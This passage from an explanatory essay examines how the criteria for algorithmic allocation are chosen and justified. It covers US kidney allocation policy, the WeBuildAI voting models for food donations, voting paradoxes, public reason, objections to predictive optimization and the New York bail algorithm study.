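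In his account, people were "worn down" until they could accept a compromise they had helped to make. He doesn't claim that everyone came to agree, but they did change their minds along the way, which a survey in 2004 would have missed. He concludes that debate creates opinions as well as revealing them.

The case also had unusual advantages. Nobody can legally buy or sell organs in the United States, so the system depends on donors' trust, and the people involved met in person for years. Even so, the participants weren't a fair sample of those affected. As Robinson says, patients who can attend a Tuesday evening meeting probably have better access to care, and some people who need a kidney never get onto the list.

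### What happened to the compromise

In ten years of debate, hardly anyone discussed geography. The country was divided into zones, and a kidney usually went to somebody in the zone where the donor had died. Median waiting times were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a New York patient, sued because a lung from a donor in nearby New Jersey could go to somebody further away who needed it less. Within days, the OPTN had replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* describes the same change for kidneys in March 2021, with circles of 250 nautical miles.

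Other changes concerned race. A formula that included patients' race had put some Black patients at a disadvantage on the list, and in 2023 the OPTN required hospitals to correct those patients' waiting times. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study in which transplant rates among Black patients rose after the correction. The OPTN has also removed race from the index it uses to rate donated kidneys.

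Meanwhile, the agreed order has come to matter less. The organisations that recover organs may skip the list when a kidney is about to become unusable. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that about 1 in 45 transplanted organs went out of order in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. It suggests several reasons, including the longer journeys that came with the circles. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, counts 4,595 kidneys that went out of order in 2024. The organisations also left the list much sooner, at a median position of 28, down from 393.

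Skipping the list may save kidneys that would otherwise be wasted. But it means staff under time pressure now choose the recipients of many organs, by standards no public meeting has discussed. Surgeons have similar influence, because they decide which kidneys to accept for their patients. ABC News quotes a kidney specialist who says that, partly for this reason, patients at some hospitals get a transplant about 16 times as fast as at others.

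The OPTN had been planning to replace its categories of patients with a single score for each patient, a system called continuous distribution. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) records one person's objection at a public meeting that the plan "closely resembles LYFT". The OPTN stopped work on the plan for kidneys in July 2025 because HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, wanted the out-of-order offers dealt with first. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency was reviewing three draft proposals in January 2026, including one for kidneys that are hard to place.

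### Models that vote on behalf of people

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, has to choose among hundreds of food pantries and similar organisations while donated food is still fresh, so it can't hold a public meeting about each donation. In a project called WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues published in 2019, people involved in the donations trained computer models to vote on their behalf.

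*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which shares some authors with the food project, describes an early version. The voters were a few dozen donors, volunteers, employees of the charity and representatives of the organisations that received food. Each voter compared pairs of possible recipients, in many cases up to 100 pairs, and chose which should get a donation. A program then built a model of that person's judgment. The models correctly predicted about 90 percent of the voters' choices between two recipients.

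When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the *Borda rule*, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains. This rule gives each option points based on its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

This gives people who would never see the software's code some control over its results. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring a system closer to local values. It says people are more inclined to trust such tools when they understand how and why the tools use certain data, and warns that people get tired of consultations that change nothing.

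The models preserve what the voters thought when they made the comparisons. The patients and doctors in the kidney debate changed their minds by listening to one another. A model can't update its owner's views that way, so the charity would have to bring people back to talk and then retrain the models. Somebody also had to choose the voters, and the people who eat the food had a say only through the organisations that feed them.

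The voting rule involves a choice too. Suppose each model gives a pantry one point for every pantry it ranks lower. Three models rank pantry A first, B second and C last, while two rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although three of the five models prefer A to B. If C, which had no chance of winning, closes for the day and drops off the list, the winner changes to A, which beats B by 3 points to 2.

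### When majorities go round in a circle

A simple majority vote between two options avoids that problem, but it has another. Suppose three groups of equal size have to choose a standard for allocating an organ.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | Need | Waiting time | Benefit |
| Patients long on the list | Waiting time | Benefit | Need |
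| Younger patients | Benefit | Need | Waiting time |

Two out of three groups prefer need to waiting time, two prefer waiting time to benefit, and two prefer benefit to need. Whichever standard the hospital adopts, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

A chair who knows the groups' preferences can get whichever standard she wants by choosing the order of the votes, even though each vote is fair. If she first puts need against waiting time, need wins and then loses to benefit. If she starts with waiting time against benefit, waiting time wins and then loses to need. If she starts with benefit against need, benefit wins and then loses to waiting time.

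The Borda rule doesn't help here, because all three standards get the same number of points. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options has some problem of this kind. If a method always produces a consistent order, respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one voter, its order of two options will sometimes depend on how people rank a third.

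Cycles needn't be common. If the younger patients ranked waiting time second and need last, waiting time would beat each of the other standards by two groups to one. Discussion can change rankings in this way by persuading people that one option is an acceptable compromise, and this may be part of what happened with kidneys. But a vote alone can't guarantee that the affected people have a collective preference for the system to follow.

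### Reasons that everyone could accept

If counting preferences can't always settle the matter, perhaps the standard should depend on the reasons behind them. Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), applies the idea of public reason, best known from the political philosophy of John Rawls. People in a free society disagree deeply about religion and how to live, so those who hold power over them should justify its use by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Binns argues that organisations should be able to justify their systems' decisions in this way, along with the assumptions those systems make about what counts as evidence.

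A benefits office could then rank claimants by how urgently they need money, but not by how often they attend church. The requirement protects minorities better than a vote does, since a churchgoing majority might well vote to rank by attendance. It also lets a rejected claimant argue that the reason is unacceptable or that the system doesn't follow it.

Too many standards pass the test. A reasonable person could accept need, waiting time or benefit as a reason to give somebody a kidney, and could see why others prefer a different one. Public reason would exclude a rule that favoured the surgeon's friends, but it would not settle the choice between the three groups in the table. Critics also object to the word "reasonable", because whoever decides which people count as reasonable can exclude the most awkward dissenters.

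A public authority could use the test to rule some standards out and then choose among the rest by a procedure with a deadline, such as a board vote after public hearings. The OPTN did something close to this, although it took ten years. That much procedure would be absurd for a private firm hiring two salespeople, but the firm could still owe applicants an honest statement of its criteria.

### Should some choices not rest on prediction at all?

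All these positions assume that once somebody has chosen the standard, a system can use it. *Against Predictive Optimization* challenges this for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide how to treat that person. Wang and colleagues don't rely on any particular theory of legitimacy. They argue that such a system must at least be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers claim, and they give seven reasons why it usually won't be:

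- *A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.* A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra help won't change that.
- *The target may differ from the real aim.* The police may want more speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads.
- *The training data may not fit the place of use.* Some US courts use a national risk tool although violent reoffending in their area is less than a tenth as common as in its training data. As a result, its thresholds recommend detaining too many people.
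- *People's lives are hard to predict.* A company called Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis model, but a later study found 0.63.
- *Errors fall unequally on different groups.* Adjusting the model can't fully prevent this, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.
- *A proper right of appeal is expensive.* People need explanations, access to their data and somebody to review the case, which uses up the savings from automation.
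- *People adapt to the system.* COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be treated roughly, and it isn't hard to guess the best answer.

Wang and colleagues tested these seven objections on eight systems and report at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. The systems were COMPAS, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (scoring families for child abuse), HireVue (scoring job applicants), EAB Navigate (finding students at risk of dropping out), Upstart (loans), Optum's ImpactPro (medical risk), Velogica (life insurance) and a Facebook system for predicting suicide.

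The evidence is uneven, and for Velogica it is partial or circumstantial on every point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little developers disclose and how few researchers have studied some systems. They chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random, so the cases don't show how common the faults are among less important systems.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. At present, critics have to prove that each new system does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead make developers answer 27 questions before using a system. The alternatives they suggest are partial lotteries, simple published categories, or making the resource less scarce. For example, a city with too few beds for homeless people might do better to pay for more beds than for a better way to ration them.

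A defender of prediction can reply that somebody still has to decide today who gets a bed. Human judges and caseworkers also make predictions, often bad ones, and few of them fully explain their reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. The case for banning prediction therefore depends partly on how prediction compares with what people do without it.

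### Judges against an algorithm

The best-known comparison is about bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and any criminal record.

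The researchers could see what happened only to defendants whom judges had released. To deal with this selective labels problem, they compared lenient and strict judges who handled similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss a court date. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss one. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat them as if they had been jailed. If 6 of those 10 missed court, 12 absences remain among the other 80, fewer than the strict judge's 15.

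In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. It could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. The 41.9 percent figure depends on estimates of what people whom judges had jailed would have done if released.

These results answer some of the seven objections better than others. An algorithm's predictions can be inaccurate and still be better than a judge's. The mismatch between prediction and intervention is also smaller here than with tutoring, since jailing a defendant stops him from leaving town and missing court. And if the aim is to jail fewer people, giving up the algorithm would keep some people in jail who could have been released.

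But individual predictions remained poor. Judges released some defendants from the riskiest 1 percent, the group the algorithm would have jailed first. About 56 percent of those released missed a court date, and the other 44 percent came back as required. The study didn't test whether defendants could understand or challenge their scores. It was also a simulation, and a real judge may ignore a score or follow it only when it confirms what he already thinks.

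The comparison also covers only two options, jail and release. Wang and colleagues suggest a third, helping defendants get to court. If a reminder or bus fare would bring in most of those who would otherwise miss their hearing, even a court that ranked people for jail very accurately would jail many of them unnecessarily.

New York's legislature set the standard that both the judges and the algorithm applied. Many other states let judges consider whether a defendant is dangerous. An algorithm trained to predict violence would select different people for jail. A programmer could make that change in an afternoon by choosing a different column of the data, but the algorithm's advantage over the judges wouldn't give her the authority to do it.
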